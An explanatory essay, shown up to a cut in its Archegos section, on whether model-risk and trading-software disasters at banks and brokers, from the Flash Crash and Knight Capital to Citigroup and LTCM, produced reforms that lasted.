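# Do Corporate Model-Risk Disasters Produce Durable Changes in Practice?

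## Model risk, and what counts as a lasting change

Banks, brokers and investment funds use models to make many of their daily decisions, such as what price to quote for a security or how much a trading desk may hold. A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Model risk is the chance of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, a definition close to that in the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's earlier *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gave two causes. A model may contain basic errors that make its estimates inaccurate even for its intended use, or people may apply a model that works as intended to the wrong task or misunderstand its limits.

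A sound model can be misused, as when a lorry driver follows a satnav made for cars. The satnav uses a map, a position and a destination to estimate the best route. It has no data on the lorry's height, width or weight, so it may send the driver towards a low bridge. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, has listed lorries that hit bridges or got stuck in villages, often after following a satnav. One blocked a street in Bristol for 15 hours. Correcting the map would not have helped, because it was fine for cars. The councils instead wanted to ban lorry drivers from using car devices, which would control how people use the model.

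A model-risk disaster is a loss large enough to threaten a firm or disturb a market, in which a model or an automated trading system was a main cause. The definition names trading systems separately because many of them follow fixed rules and estimate nothing, and the Federal Reserve's current definition of a model excludes such software. In Britain, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects banks to consider applying the controls they use for models to complex rule-based algorithms that materially affect business decisions (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023).

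### How each kind of failure loses money

A trading program can lose money by sending orders that nobody wanted. On 1 August 2012 a disused piece of code became active on one server at the US broker Knight Capital. For about 45 minutes the firm's order router, the program that passes customers' orders to the exchanges, kept trading to fill 212 small orders that it had already filled. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. A firm in that position loses money because its own buying drives up the prices it pays, and because it must then sell the shares at whatever price the market will give. The loss came to more than $460 million, or about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*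 (2013).

A credit model that understates defaults loses money more slowly. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, gives the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. To break even, the bank must charge about 5.26% interest. If the model is wrong and ten people default, the bank collects about £94.74 and is £5.26 short. No single loan looks like a mistake, and the shortfall appears only when borrowers stop paying, perhaps years after the bank set the interest rate.

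Whether the bank survives depends on its capital, which is the money that shareholders put in plus the profits that the bank has kept. Capital equals what a bank owns minus what it owes, so losses reduce it first. If the bank in the example raised its £100 from £92 of deposits and £8 of capital, the shortfall leaves it with £2.74 of capital and it carries on. If it raised £96 from deposits and £4 from capital, it cannot repay its depositors in full. Capital is a source of funding that the bank may already have lent out, so Farag and colleagues warn that it is misleading to talk of banks setting capital aside, as people often do and as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* does.

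Regulators require more capital against riskier assets, so a model that understates defaults can also leave a bank with too little capital when the losses arrive. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how, before the 2008 crisis, banks could hold much less capital against securities that credit-rating agencies rated highly. The largest category of loss in the crisis, which the International Monetary Fund estimated at $290 billion in October 2008, came from securities that banks had assembled from slices of other securities, mostly mortgage-backed ones.

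A risk model can lead a firm to take a position that is too large. The usual measure is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. If a desk has a one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99% confidence, the firm expects the desk to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100, but the figure does not show how much more. The legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* describes an estimate of the "maximum amount" a position could lose within a stated confidence interval, and a hurried reader can easily miss the confidence interval. Analysts at Goldman Sachs wrote in 1996, in a passage that Glasserman (1999) quotes, that they thought of the number as a regularly occurring event and "not as a 'worst case'".

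Firms set trading limits in terms of value at risk, so a model that halves the estimate lets a desk hold roughly twice the position under the same limit. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that cut the estimate for a portfolio of credit derivatives by 50% while the portfolio was over its limit. The change brought the portfolio back under the limit, and the traders added to the position. Market moves then caused the portfolio to lose at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

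Banks that deal with hedge funds face the same difficulty with their clients' positions. A prime broker is a bank that lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. It protects itself with initial margin, the collateral a client posts when it opens a position. Margin works more like a tenant's deposit; the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, notes in its glossary that it is not part payment for a purchase. Suppose a fund posts $10 million against a $100 million position, the position loses $25 million, and the fund cannot pay. The broker keeps the deposit and loses the other $15 million. Static margin stays at the level the two sides first agreed. Dynamic margin changes with the position's risk, so it could have let the broker collect more before the fall, if the broker's model had shown the increased risk.

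### Four levels of change

A post-incident change is any change to rules, controls or habits made in response to a disaster. A narrow fix prevents only the exact fault that occurred, as deleting the disused code at Knight would have done. A broad change covers the whole class of faults. A kill switch is an example, because it stops all orders from a trading system at once, whatever has gone wrong inside it. The driver of a change is whoever caused it, which may be the firm, its industry, its trading partners or a regulator.

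Narrow or broad, a change can reach four levels:

1. A rule is written. A regulator issues a binding rule, or supervisory guidance, which sets out expectations without the force of a binding rule. Or the firm rewrites its own policy.
2. A control is installed. The firm now has software, staff or a procedure that can carry the rule out. A team for validation belongs here: people other than the builders, who check that a model works and find out where it fails.
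3. The control is used when it costs money. Somebody halts the system, cuts the position or turns the client away, and the firm gives up revenue as a result.
4. The loss does not recur.

Knight and JPMorgan failed at different points on this list. When Knight's router ran out of control, a binding SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it, and the screen staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits. JPMorgan's staff reported limit breaches to management. The investment office that ran the portfolio exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

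A hypothetical bank shows how practice can drift from policy over time. The bank loses $300 million on an oversized position, and its board requires any desk over its value-at-risk limit to cut back by the next evening. The bank installs software that detects breaches and blocks new trades. In the first year, a desk goes slightly over its limit and sells a little, at a cost of $40,000. In the fourth year, the same desk goes far over, and selling would turn a $9 million paper loss into a real one. The head of the desk argues that prices will recover, and the risk manager grants a two-week exception, then renews it six times. The policy has not changed and the software still runs, so an inspector who checked only those two things would conclude that the reform was still working. The inspector would have to read the log of exceptions to find out that it had stopped.

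Evidence gets harder to find further down the list. Anyone can look up a regulator's rule, but somebody has to inspect a firm to learn whether it installed a control, and has to observe staff at the right moment to learn whether they use the control when doing so is costly. The absence of a repeat loss is easy to observe but proves little over short periods. If a certain kind of disaster strikes a firm once in fifty years on average, the firm has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one even if it reforms nothing.

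### Measuring how long a change lasts

A change is durable if it is still in force, and people still follow it, after a stated number of years. Those years could be counted from the disaster, the promise to change, the formal adoption of the change or the date it took effect, and the choice affects the result. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the rule that Knight later broke. The first compliance date was 14 July 2011, and the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to the end of that November. Knight's loss came 21 months after the rule's adoption and about a year after the first compliance date. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least that date, so the rule had never produced the required change at that firm.

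Measuring how long a change lasts from the date it takes effect seems fairest, since nobody has to follow it before then. But this method leaves out promises that nobody carried out, which should be counted separately because omitting them makes reforms look more durable than the full set of announcements.

A reform's duration ends when it is repealed or first weakened in a real way. A regulator may raise the size threshold so that fewer firms fall under a rule, or turn a requirement into a recommendation. Inside a firm, weakening more often means routine exceptions, a higher limit or a smaller validation team. Weakening can be hard to judge, since a higher limit may be no looser at a bank that has doubled in size, and an unchanged dollar limit is in effect looser at a bank that has lost half its capital. It can also be hard to date. Outsiders tend to learn that a control has lapsed only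 when investigators come in after the next loss, and if they date the lapse from that discovery, they overstate how long the reform lasted.

Recent reforms raise a different problem, which statisticians call censoring, because observation ends before we can see how long the reforms last. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles took effect on 17 May 2024, so by December 2026 they had been in force for about two and a half years. It would be premature to count them as a permanent success, but recording two and a half years as their full lifespan would make reforms in general look shorter-lived than they are.

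The removal rate avoids both mistakes. It is the number of reforms repealed or weakened, divided by the total years for which all the reforms were observed. Suppose regulators repeal one reform after 5 years and weaken another after 9, while a third is still intact after 23 years and a fourth after 3. That makes two removals in 40 years of observation, or 5% a year. The newest reform adds three years to the total without being counted as either a success or a failure. If the rate were the same every year, a new reform would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. This estimate depends heavily on the rate being constant, but a reform may be safest while people remember the disaster and most at risk once they have forgotten it.

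### Which disasters people remember

Memorable disasters are a biased sample of model failures. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, counts reported bridge strikes whatever their cause, and *A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours* gives a total of 1,666 for the year to March 2025. Model errors at banks have no comparable public count. Most of the losses outsiders can study were big or embarrassing enough to bring in investigators. The Senate subcommittee collected nearly 90,000 documents on JPMorgan's trades, while a bank that quietly loses $20 million to a bad pricing model leaves no such record.

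Relying on famous cases biases the record in more than one direction. Famous disasters bring pressure from politicians, shareholders and regulators, so firms probably promise and carry out more reforms after them than after ordinary ones, and the record will exaggerate how often firms reform. But it will underrepresent controls that worked, because a kill switch that stops a faulty program after three seconds makes no news. Reforms that hold also draw no inquiry, unlike those that lapse and end in a second disaster. Firms destroyed by a disaster drop out because they have no later practice to examine.

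People who forecast how AI laboratories will behave use this record despite its faults. Like financial firms, the laboratories run complex systems under commercial pressure and promise changes after public incidents, but they have made such promises for only a few years. Financial firms have made them for decades, and many of the changes have a date of adoption and some have a date of repeal.

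## Case reports: trading software failures from 2010 to 2022

Trading software fails quickly and records timestamps, so regulators can often reconstruct a failure minute by minute and list the controls that were running at the time. Between 2010 and 2022, they did this for several cases in which a program sent unintended orders and the firm's own checks failed to stop them.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

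A fund manager wanted to hedge part of a $75 billion portfolio by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow Jones Industrial Average briefly fell more than 1,000 points, wiping out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

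At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, although the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010) said that this and its other controls had worked as designed. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. The pause, which CME had installed before the crash, needed no human decision. It covered only futures, however, and a larger collapse in ordinary shares began at about the moment the futures market steadied and had mostly passed by 3 p.m.

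The rules that followed included the SEC's market access rule, which already applied to Knight Capital when its router malfunctioned.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on the router's servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares already traded to stop once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight didn't retest the function because it didn't intend to use it again.

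In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new retail trading scheme due to open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. Its new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused that function's flag, a setting on each order that told the router which code to run. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still held Power Peg.

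Installing software in stages is meant to expose a fault while it is still small. Here it did not expose the fault, presumably because the exchange's scheme had not yet opened, so no live order carried the flag.

The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

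After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router.

Senior staff could see almost immediately that a large position was building up. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

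In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $2.2 million per customer order.

Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places to catch this fault. Several systems checked orders before they reached the router, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A price limit stopped the router from paying more than 9.5% above the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 had. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for when certain strategies lost too much, and other groups had written procedures for installing code, but the router had neither.

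The market access rule did not close these gaps because Knight's compliance staff had already decided that the firm met it. Before the first deadline in July 2011, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one functioned, but they did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule required but, because of a drafting error, certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

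*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that some market experts partly blamed the exchange. The SEC had approved the retail scheme only in early July, and James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said that exchanges usually try new platforms on a few stocks first. Exchange officials replied that they had published the details the previous October, that Knight had successfully tested the system, and that they had told firms to start with only a few stocks. Knight's rivals faced the same timetable and do not appear to have had similar trouble, so the exchange's haste can explain only a small part of the loss.

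### The October 2011 loss

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an incident unrelated to the router. Over a weekend in October 2011, it used test data for a disaster recovery rehearsal. One of its market-making desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday. Its system automatically quoted prices based on them, and other traders dealt at those prices.

Knight made three changes:

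- It limited the quoting system to market hours.
- It made the system stop quoting after receiving an execution, meaning a completed trade.
- It added a check of the test data to the disaster-recovery checklist.

All three fixes were narrow. They made it less likely that the same desk would trade on leftover test data again, but they did not address the router. The second fix contained a more general idea, that a system should stop when its trading departs from what the firm expects. Had Knight applied that idea to every system that sent orders, it could have stopped the router long before 45 minutes had passed. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly", limiting itself to "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

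The SEC wrote this after the larger loss, when the connection was easy to see, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. An engineer in 2011 might reasonably have given a quoting system that had just failed priority over a router that had run for years. But the market access rule gave Knight another reason to check its other systems, because it required the firm to keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly. The desk that lost the $7.5 million did not appear in that description until July 2012, a few weeks before the larger loss, which was about 60 times the size.

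The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in the first case brought under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its router and the link between its capital limits and its orders. By then it had merged with another trading firm, Getco, so any later reforms took place in a different company. Knight is therefore a poor case for measuring how long reforms last, though it is the best-documented case of a narrow fix.

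### What firms and exchanges built

Knight's failure was less unusual than the size of its loss suggests. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, drew on interviews with people at more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. It reported that every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money and two of the four clearing brokers, which stand behind their customers' trades. Most firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies because each check slowed orders down. One firm added checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but introduced a bug that caused a second incident.

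The Chicago Fed proposed controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a cap on the number of orders sent in a given time, a kill switch, and limits on a firm's daily position and losses. Kill switches came closest to being widely adopted, and exchanges built them. In September 2012 the four largest US exchange groups said they would be ready to put them in place. *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that by early December two of the four, Direct Edge and Bats, had automatic and manual switches running, and Bats had added similar controls at its European exchange. The other two, NYSE Euronext and Nasdaq, had still only promised them.

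No rule required the exchanges to act that autumn, but they were under pressure. The SEC had held a roundtable on trading errors in October, where kill switches were a main theme, and Flanagan suggested that the exchanges may have hoped to head off tougher legislation. The trading firms interviewed by the Chicago Fed said they were looking to regulators to set and monitor best practice.

Evidence of change inside trading firms is thinner. Marc Vesecky, chief risk officer of the high-frequency firm Tower Research Capital, told a conference that such firms had "learned a lot" from Knight and listed many controls in use at his own, according to *HFT firms 'learned a lot' from Knight Capital loss*. A firm's description of its own controls is weak evidence, especially from the person in charge of them, and it provides little evidence about firms that weren't at the conference. For staged deployment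 and position limits, the record in the months after Knight consists mostly of advice. Knight had already deployed in stages and had position limits, but nothing enforced the limits.

Critics doubted that kill switches would work. An exchange cannot easily tell a faulty program from a firm with many genuine orders. If it sets the threshold high enough to avoid stopping genuine orders, the switch may never trip, and if a person has to decide, the decision may come too late. The Chicago Fed found that sometimes nobody in the chain could see a firm's whole position, so a switch at one exchange stops the orders there while the same program carries on at the others.

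The more worrying objection is that a kill switch could spread disruption to other firms. In October 2013, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported a view among industry experts that shutting down rogue algorithms could backfire. For example, a firm that had bought shares and was about to sell futures against them would be left with an unhedged position if the switch cut it off. Other firms that rely on its prices would lose them, and if they had similar switches, those might trip too.

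How dangerous a kill switch is depends on how much trading it stops. Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading and the faulty router roughly 1%, so a switch that stopped only the router would have removed far less from the market than one that disconnected the firm. Leaving the router on was also harmful, because it distorted prices in dozens of stocks until it was stopped. The danger justifies building and testing switches for individual systems, but not going without a switch.

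### Everbright and Goldman Sachs in August 2013

Two large failures came within a few days of each other, a little over a year after Knight's.

On 16 August 2013 a flaw in the trading software of Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, generated 23.4 billion yuan of mistaken buy orders. About 7.27 billion yuan of them went through, and the Shanghai Composite Index rose 5.96% in three minutes, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The Shanghai Stock Exchange's monitoring system produced dozens of alerts between 11:05 and 11:07. Its staff traced the buying to Everbright's own account and asked the firm for a report, according to the exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*. This process was too slow for a three-minute surge. According to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop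 Erroneous Trading* (2013), Everbright had to pull power plugs to stop the orders, which suggests that it had no working kill switch.

Everbright had begun designing the system in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that China's securities regulator blamed insufficient testing and found that the department running the system had never been part of the firm's internal risk controls. According to *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (CNNMoney, 2013), Everbright made 87.2 million yuan by betting on falling prices before it disclosed the error, and the regulator treated this as insider trading. The regulator barred four former executives from the industry for life. The case shows that this department in Shanghai had not learned from Knight's failure, but it is not evidence that a reform decayed, because the department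 had no controls to begin with.

Goldman Sachs is a fairer test because it was a large US broker subject to the market access rule and had watched Knight nearly fail. On 20 August 2013, after Goldman installed new software for matching options orders, a configuration error turned contingent orders into live ones, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening (SEC, 2015).

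Goldman had two controls that could have stopped most of this. One compared each order's price with the market, but the acceptable range Goldman used before the market opened was so wide that $1 orders passed. The range it used during the day would have caught thousands of them. The other control, which was close to a kill switch, was a set of circuit breakers that cut off outgoing messages when there were too many. They tripped, but an employee lifted several of them. Staff responsible for the breakers did not fully understand Goldman's policies on using them. In terms of the four levels of change, Goldman had installed the breakers, but they failed in use when keeping them on would have interrupted business.

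The SEC also found that Goldman calculated how much of its capital it was using only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders if it went over the limit, although this weakness played no part in the incident. At Knight's average pace, a firm could build up more than $4 billion of unwanted positions in 30 minutes. A year after Knight's failure, Goldman still had no automatic stop of the kind Knight had lacked, even though the rule had been in force since 2011.

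Goldman lost $38 million and paid a $7 million penalty. According to The Star, it could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled many trades or adjusted their prices under their obvious-error rules. The gap between Goldman's loss and Knight's is therefore weak evidence of whether firms' own controls had improved.

### Citigroup, 2018 to 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm has the longest record, because British regulators investigated four years of its controls. Citigroup's European business had a series of small incidents before the large one, and fixed each. In May 2018 it lost $2.7 million when its software sent an order too large for an exchange to accept, and staff sent part of the purchase again without the matching sale. Citigroup added a check of orders against each exchange's size limit. In November 2020 a software update applied price limits to the wrong orders.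 The trader had clicked through a pop-up warning, and said such warnings appeared often. Citigroup soon removed the faulty limit but did not change the pop-up.

The third incident, described in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), happened in May 2021 and resembled Knight's. Citigroup had asked its technology team to remove some checks from its order router because another system already performed them. A bug in the change also switched off the control against duplicate orders. Months later the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one share, and it sent more than a million before staff cancelled the parent order by hand. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect it because the disabled control could no longer produce alerts.

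In August 2020, Citigroup's auditors also reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override warnings in the European order-entry system. This weakness would matter most a year later. That same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It also criticised Citigroup's controls in each of its annual reviews from 2019 to 2021.

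On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit cost about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The screen should have shown the mistake, but a price feed was down and the software used minus 1 as the price. The box the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

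The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, describes what each control did next. A hard block stops a trader and cannot be overridden, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss.

| Control | What it did on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Hard block on the value of a whole basket | New York's desk had one from May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The European desk had none. |
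| Hard blocks on single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion and let $196 billion through. |
| Hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume | Covered orders sent straight to the market, but not those sent to Citigroup's trading algorithm. |
| Soft blocks | Their warnings shared one box with 65 messages from the hard blocks. Only 18 of the 711 lines were visible, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the rest. |
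| Suspension of a share after a large price move | Tripped at 15%, raised from 5% in March 2020. Suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. |
| Live monitoring | One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out most of the suspensions. |

A final box then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The algorithm spread the orders over the day and suspended most of them, so Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion before the trader noticed an odd position and cancelled everything 14 minutes later. The amount sold was still 24 times what the trader intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

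The controls therefore helped considerably. Citigroup's mistaken instruction was more than 60 times the size of Knight's unwanted positions, but its loss was about a tenth as large. The remaining checks might have helped much less if the algorithm had sent all its orders at once, so some of the credit belongs to its gradual trading, which Citigroup chose for other reasons.

New York's hard block lasted at least nine years, longer than most controls in these cases, but in that time nobody copied it to the European desk, which used the same order system. It was introduced nine months after Knight's loss, which may have prompted it, though the regulators gave no reason. Citigroup weakened another control, the price-move suspension, by tripling its threshold during the market turmoil at the start of the Covid pandemic. It had an understandable reason for the change but then did not review the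 threshold for 26 months. The suspension kept running throughout, so a check that it still existed would not have shown that it had been weakened.

Citigroup repaired these gaps quickly after it lost money. It cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million on 5 May and returned the price-move threshold to 5% the next day. On 13 May it added the basket block and extended the daily-volume block to the algorithm. The missing control took 11 days to install, so cost and technical difficulty are unlikely to explain a nine-year delay.

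Two months later the Prudential Regulation Authority ordered an independent review. The reviewers agreed that Citigroup had acted to prevent a similar incident, but found that it still tested its systems one at a time rather than following an order through all of them. Testing them separately was the broader weakness, because the mistaken basket had passed through several systems that each worked more or less as designed.

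In May 2024 the FCA fined the London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's European unit almost €13 million for inadequate trading controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). By then Citigroup had dealt with most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified. It planned to finish the rest by the end of 2025, more than five years after the auditors reported that nobody was monitoring the overrides.

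## Case reports: bank lending to hedge funds, 1998 to 2021

The order block that Citigroup lacked would have cost it almost nothing on an ordinary day, but a bank that demands more margin, or collateral, from a hedge fund may lose the fund to a bank that demands less. Hedge funds are private investment funds that face few legal limits on what they trade or how much they borrow, so regulators have mostly relied on the banks that lend to them to limit their risks. The margin those banks demanded between 1998 and 2021 shows what happens to a reform when keeping it puts a firm's revenue at risk every day.

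Variation margin covers price moves that have already happened. Each day, whichever side has lost money on a position pays the other. Initial margin covers possible moves between the day a client stops paying and the day the bank finishes selling the client's positions. Dealers usually set it to cover 95% to 99% of likely price changes over one day to two weeks, according to *Hedge Funds, Financial Intermediation, and Systemic Risk* (Kambhu, Schuermann and Stiroh, 2007), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper.

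A futures contract on 12.5 million yen, for example, was worth about $108,000 in March 2007. The exchange rate's volatility was 8.4% a year, or about 0.53% a day. Multiplying that by 2.33, the 99% point of a normal distribution, gives a one-day value at risk of about $1,300, and the exchange charged $1,350. If volatility doubled, the formula would give twice the margin, but a bank that had promised its client a fixed margin could not raise it.

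### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund, lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September 1998, including $1.8 billion in August alone. *Long-Term Capital Management* (GAO, 1999), a report by Congress's auditors, put the fund's leverage at 28 to 1, meaning it held $28 of assets for each dollar of capital. A fall of less than 4% in the value of those assets would have wiped out its capital. Most hedge funds that borrowed had ratios below 2 to 1. Large securities firms had ratios between 22 to 1 and 34 to 1, but their assets were less volatile and they had more ways to raise money.

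LTCM and its lenders thought the fund's risks were well spread because it traded in markets around the world. But it used similar strategies in each market, and when Russia stopped paying its debts in August 1998, those strategies failed together. The banks' risk models underestimated how large such a shock could be and did not fully account for how prices would move if the lenders all had to sell LTCM's positions at once.

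Initial margin is meant to cover that kind of loss, but LTCM had negotiated terms that required none. Its lenders collected variation margin and treated that as enough. Bank examiners made a similar mistake by looking for large exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM did not stand out on that measure at any bank.

Competition and LTCM's reputation had helped it get these terms. Its partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and two Nobel laureates. Some firms refused to deal with LTCM, and LTCM officials thought this was because those firms believed it would not disclose enough about its strategies. A bank could therefore have kept to its standards if it was willing to give up the business.

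In September 1998 the Federal Reserve arranged for LTCM's lenders to take over the fund because it feared that a rushed sale of the fund's positions would disrupt markets. Fourteen firms, including Credit Suisse's investment bank, put in about $3.6 billion. If LTCM had failed, its 17 largest trading partners might have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion, but regulators did not think this would bankrupt any of the main partners.

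The Federal Reserve then examined the banks that dealt most with hedge funds. Laurence Meyer, a member of its board, told Congress that some banks had inadequate policies for lending to hedge funds, others did not follow their policies, and the problems went beyond LTCM (Meyer (1999), in *Mr Meyer's testimony on the Federal Reserve's policy guidance to banks*). The Federal Reserve had issued guidance on hedge funds in 1994, and Meyer acknowledged that one could argue the basic principles had been "well documented in supervisory guidance for several years". The Federal Reserve had also surveyed large banks a few months before the crisis and concluded that their procedures were adequate, without checking how they actually lent.

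### The tightening of 1999 and how it wore off

Supervisors responded with more guidance between January and July 1999. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published a paper on sound practices for dealing with highly leveraged funds, and US bank and securities regulators issued their own guidance. Supervisors asked banks to investigate their clients, test their exposures against severe market moves and set limits, but did not specify a minimum margin.

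At the request of the SEC's chairman, 12 large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group in January 1999. That summer the group recommended stress tests that allowed for markets in which nobody would buy, and it proposed that firms voluntarily give regulators the names of their largest trading partners. GAO pointed out that firms could withhold this information and that regulators could not verify it.

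Banks tightened lending at first. In March 1999 Meyer reported a "significant tightening of credit standards on hedge funds" and said that banks were improving their controls out of self-interest. Surveys by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which GAO cites, found that banks had raised margins and were visiting funds to inspect them. Every firm surveyed had less exposure to hedge funds in mid-1999 than before the crisis. The surveys relied on what the firms reported about themselves, and the firms' exposure was slowly rising again by the end of the survey period.

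The Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reported in its *Update of the FSF Report on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2007) that competition was pushing initial margins back down. Some large dealers were again letting big hedge funds trade certain derivatives and borrow against securities with no initial margin. Hedge funds' assets had grown more than fivefold since 1999, to perhaps $1.6 trillion, and by one estimate the funds provided 15% to 20% of investment banks' revenue. A bank that insisted on 1999 margins would therefore have risked losing much more business than it would have in 1999.

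The decline was uneven. Prime brokers in London, whom the British regulator had surveyed since October 2004, had kept leverage roughly steady and still held plenty of spare collateral. The forum traced the weaker terms to derivatives and securities financing, much of which took place outside prime brokerage.

Other improvements lasted longer. GAO's *Hedge Funds* (2008) found that examinations from 2004 to 2007 showed banks managing hedge-fund risks better than before LTCM, and lenders told GAO they investigated clients more thoroughly and had tightened credit standards. Regulators still worried that lenders sometimes relaxed those standards to win clients. Both accounts could be true. A bank pays for a better risk system mostly upfront, and clients hardly notice it, but they notice the margin rate at once and can compare it with a rival's.

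Nobody can say exactly how far margins fell, because Kambhu and colleagues wrote that the data needed to study competition and margin levels were not available. They also warned that lower margins may reflect healthy competition if the earlier ones had been unnecessarily high, which is a fair objection to treating every cut after 1999 as a lapse. They concluded that the banks' controls remained the best defence. By the time GAO reported, the lenders had not suffered material losses on hedge funds in the market turmoil that began in the summer of 2007.

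The Policy Group published further reports in 2005 and in August 2008, about six weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. The group could recommend good practice, but it could not stop a member from offering a client better terms than its rivals did.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund, Tiger Asia, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Credit Suisse had dealt with him since 2003 and lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. The bank's board commissioned an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people and collected over 10 million documents. Credit Suisse's resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how the bank set Archegos's margin over several years.

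Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank usually buys the shares itself to offset what it owes or receives. If the client stops paying, the bank is left holding shares that are falling in price.

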